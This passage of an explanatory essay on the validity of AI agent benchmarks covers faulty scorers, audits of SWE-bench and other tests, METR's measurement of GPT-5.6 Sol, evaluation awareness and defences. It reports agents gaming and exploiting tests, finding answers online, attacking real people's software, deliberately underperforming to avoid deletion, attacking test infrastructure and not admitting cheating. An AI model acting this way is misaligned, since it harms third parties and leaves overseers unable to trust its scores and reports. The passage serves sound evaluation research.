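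Repeating an experiment with the same code and items checks for mistakes and lucky runs, but it also repeats any flaw in the items. A replication by another team that writes its own items from the same description is a better test of the general claim. Mitchell observes that such exchanges between sceptical groups are common in psychology but rare in AI evaluation. Providers can change or withdraw a commercial model, so researchers should keep complete logs so that another team can reanalyse the original answers even if it can no longer run the model.

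## Faulty scoring and agents that exploit or recognise the test

Complete logs also let researchers check whether an agent earned its score in the intended way. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for a trustworthy score. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target skill. *Outcome validity* means that the scorer passes an attempt if and only if it solves the task.

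τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk, fell short on both. Some of its airline customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the scorer checks that the booking records haven't changed. An agent that never does anything also leaves the records unchanged, so it passes without knowing any rules. These requests made up 38% of the airline tasks, so a do-nothing agent scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o at 35%.

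In a few other τ-bench tasks, the agent did have to find the right information, but the scorer only searched the agent's reply for a phrase from the database, so a reply containing the entire database would have passed.

A designer could fix the first fault by pairing each forbidden request with a nearly identical permitted one, such as a change to a refundable ticket, and giving credit only if the agent handles both correctly. The do-nothing agent would score zero on these pairs, and an agent that refused or complied at random would score 25%. The designer could fix the second fault by requiring a single short answer in a separate field.

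Both requirements can also fail in the other direction, so that a capable agent gets no credit:

| | Undeserved pass | Undeserved failure |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty task | The answer is in a file the agent can read | A website the agent needs has changed |
| Faulty scorer | The scorer accepts a list of every possible answer | The scorer demands a function name that the instructions never mention |

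### What the 2025 audits found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed construct validity in 445 language-model benchmarks presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The 29 experts who read the papers found that 78% defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 32% compared the results with a human baseline, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

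About 53% presented evidence of construct validity, but this overstates the true share because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also rough. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Still, only a great deal of misclassification could turn 16% into a majority.

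Zhu and colleagues looked specifically at agents. They turned their two requirements into a checklist, added a section on reporting, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their scoring, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The effect on scores varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | Agents could alter the tests | 100% possible without solving anything |
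| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests varied too few properties of the input | 31 points too high |
| WebArena (tasks on realistic websites) | Loose text matching and an unchecked AI grader | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks), browser section | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

The OSWorld figure may be an upper limit. The changes broke 13 of the section's 46 tasks (28%), so the score would be 28 points too low only if the agent would otherwise have passed all 13.

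Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities. Its scorer had counted a command as run if it appeared in a log, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. They found another loophole because agents kept passing one type of task in trial runs, and closing it lowered success rates by 10%.

### New audits in 2026

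*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for ways to get full marks without doing the tasks. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks.

Published scores on those benchmarks can still be informative. BenchJack deliberately looked for exploits and could study each benchmark's code beforehand, whereas most agents just receive a task. Its results show how much exploits could inflate a score, but researchers have to read an agent's logs to find out whether its score was inflated, and by how much.

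A second coding agent then tried to patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The first patch cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of patching brought that share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though a stronger auditor might still find exploits that BenchJack missed. Patches worked poorly where the agent and the scorer ran in the same environment, which suggests that designers should separate the two from the start.

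Faults in a benchmark can be slow to fix, as the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows. OpenAI released it in 2024 after experts had screened 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark for faults and kept 500. In each problem, a model must fix a real bug, and hidden tests check the fix. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59% of them had serious faults, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions.

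OpenAI had chosen the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

The audit looked only at problems that o3 tended to fail, so it was also likely to find tests that were too strict and unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. Wang and colleagues cite the audit as evidence of tests that pass incorrect solutions, but its main finding was nearly the opposite.

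OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew that advice. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken and a model passes 80%, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from its training data. The true share of broken tasks could be above 30%, because the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged.

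### Benchmarks without held-out tasks

Even a sound scorer can't detect whether a developer wrote an agent specifically for the tasks in the test. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues criticised agent benchmarks for this problem in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). STeP, a leading WebArena agent, contained handwritten procedures for the benchmark's tasks, such as how to construct the address of a user's profile page on WebArena's imitation of Reddit. This shortcut fails if the website changes its addresses, so STeP's score was weak evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar site. Measuring that would require held-out tasks on websites the developers hadn't seen.

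Some newer benchmarks take more care, including ARC-AGI-3, which uses private games. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which applies the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, keeps its agents away from the held-out data and has a separate agent calculate the scores. However, when Wang and colleagues audited WebArena in 2026, they found that agents could reach the reference answers during the test, and holding out tasks offers little protection against that.

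### Agents that search for the score

Clever Hans picked up a cue that his questioners gave him by accident, but he couldn't search for better ones. A capable AI agent can read files, search the internet and write programs, and developers often train it by rewarding success on similar tasks. It may therefore find routes to a high score that the designer never considered. A benchmark can work well for years and then fail once an agent can exploit a loophole that was always there.

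CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found some evidence of this when it searched its old test logs in 2025. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the most capable models in the logs, had solved tasks by finding published answers online, with four cases in total. Successful cheating was also rare in most of the other benchmarks. For example, o4-mini passed the tests without a proper fix on 5 of 498 SWE-bench tasks, which would raise its score by about one percentage point.

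Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The lack of a clear trend in attempts is compatible with more capable models succeeding more often.

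Audits define exploitation differently, so their rates are hard to compare. AISI counts any action outside the task's rules or scope, whatever the reason. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an attempt only if the agent's commands themselves show that it was pursuing the score by unintended means, and excludes 11 borderline cases.

### Three answers from one set of runs

The most serious published example involves GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure Sol's *time horizon*, the length of software task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. Sol exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. The result depended on what METR did with those runs:

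| Suspect runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An agent's score depends on how researchers count exploits. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 20 as intended, exploits a fault in 30 and fails the other 50. Its score is 20% if exploits count as failures, 29% if researchers exclude those tasks (20/70) and 50% if exploits count as successes.

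Counting exploits as failures assumes that the agent could not have solved any of those 30 tasks honestly, which may be too harsh. Leaving those tasks out assumes that the agent would have solved them at the same rate as the rest, which is probably too generous if it turns to exploits when it gets stuck. Leaving them out can also remove the most useful tasks, and METR was left with no data for several of its long ones. Counting exploits as successes measures how well the agent gets past the scorer. The best solution is to close the loopholes and run those 30 tasks again.

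METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That conclusion is plausible, but METR's own test gives it little support. The test can't rank Sol against Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Sol's estimate is below 16 hours if suspect runs count as failures, and above 16 hours under either of the other two ways of counting them.

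### Agents that recognise a test

People in psychology experiments often try to guess the experiment's purpose and then behave as they think the experimenter wants. Psychologists call the hints these participants rely on "demand characteristics", and sometimes disguise an experiment's purpose to avoid them. An AI agent may similarly work out that it is being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes the ability to recognise a test from the tendency to think about it and act on it. There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. In an earlier set of 1,000 transcripts that *EvalDetectBench* describes, the best result on agent tasks was 0.95, which means the model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 95% of the time.

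A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases.

Recognising a test could raise an agent's capability score in several ways. An agent that knows it faces a puzzle can assume that a solution exists and that every object is there for a reason, which isn't true of most real work. It might also take risks it would otherwise avoid. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with its hacking test. In replications, the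 model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people were simulated.

An agent that recognises a test could score lower if it has a reason to do badly. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that models could underperform when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet of them doing so spontaneously. The IAPS case need not contradict this, because the threat of deletion gave the model a motive to fail that an ordinary test of memory or planning doesn't.

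Most recent evidence concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined whether recognising a test changed how 37 open models behaved on safety benchmarks. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. However, cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how those choices would have differed without that awareness. None of this shows that models' scores for planning or memory are too high or too low.

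To test whether recognising a test changes an agent's performance, researchers could give it the same 200 office tasks in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names and a stated scoring rule, and one with realistic names and files. Scores of 70% and 69% would suggest that these signs hardly matter. Comparing runs in which the agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would be misleading, because the tasks that look most artificial may also be the easiest.

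### Defences and their costs

Reading transcripts is the most direct defence, but long ones take people a lot of time. CAISI uses several AI reviewers, gives them the intended solution and has people check what they flag. It starts with reviewers that flag too much, since a false alarm is easier to correct than a missed case. Asking the agent whether it cheated can't replace reviewing the transcript. In the UK AISI tests, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

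Clear rules make both cheating and false alarms less likely. CAISI had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code legitimate. The new rule allows agents to download the source code but forbids looking up published analyses. CAISI also runs its coding tests entirely offline, which stops agents from finding answers online but keeps them from consulting documentation that a programmer would normally use.

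A hidden scorer runs where the agent can't read or alter it, but hidden tests can enforce requirements missing from the agent's instructions, as many SWE-bench tests did. Designers can check for this by asking several engineers to solve each task from the instructions alone. The scorer is too strict if it rejects a solution that the engineers agree is correct.

Impossible tasks can serve as a control, because any pass must come from an exploit, a leaked answer or a faulty scorer. OpenAI used this reasoning when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench problems that its reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a later version of the software. A result with no passes is weaker evidence, because an agent that fails all 20 impossible tasks in a test could still have a true pass rate as high as 14% on such tasks.

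These tasks also need to run in a secure environment. When AISI accidentally set an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the test infrastructure. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

When researchers find a fault in the scorer, they can often correct it and rescore the saved answers with little work. This can change a leaderboard considerably. Zhu and colleagues report that weak tests had made 24% of the top 50 positions on SWE-bench Verified incorrect. A fault in the task takes more work to correct, because an agent that used a loophole may never have attempted an honest solution, and researchers have to run it again to see whether it can find one. If the model is no longer available, they should mark its result on that task as unknown.

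Rescoring should cover every model and include a random sample of both passes and failures. If researchers check only surprisingly high scores, they will find mostly undeserved passes, and their corrections will push scores down even if undeserved failures are just as common.
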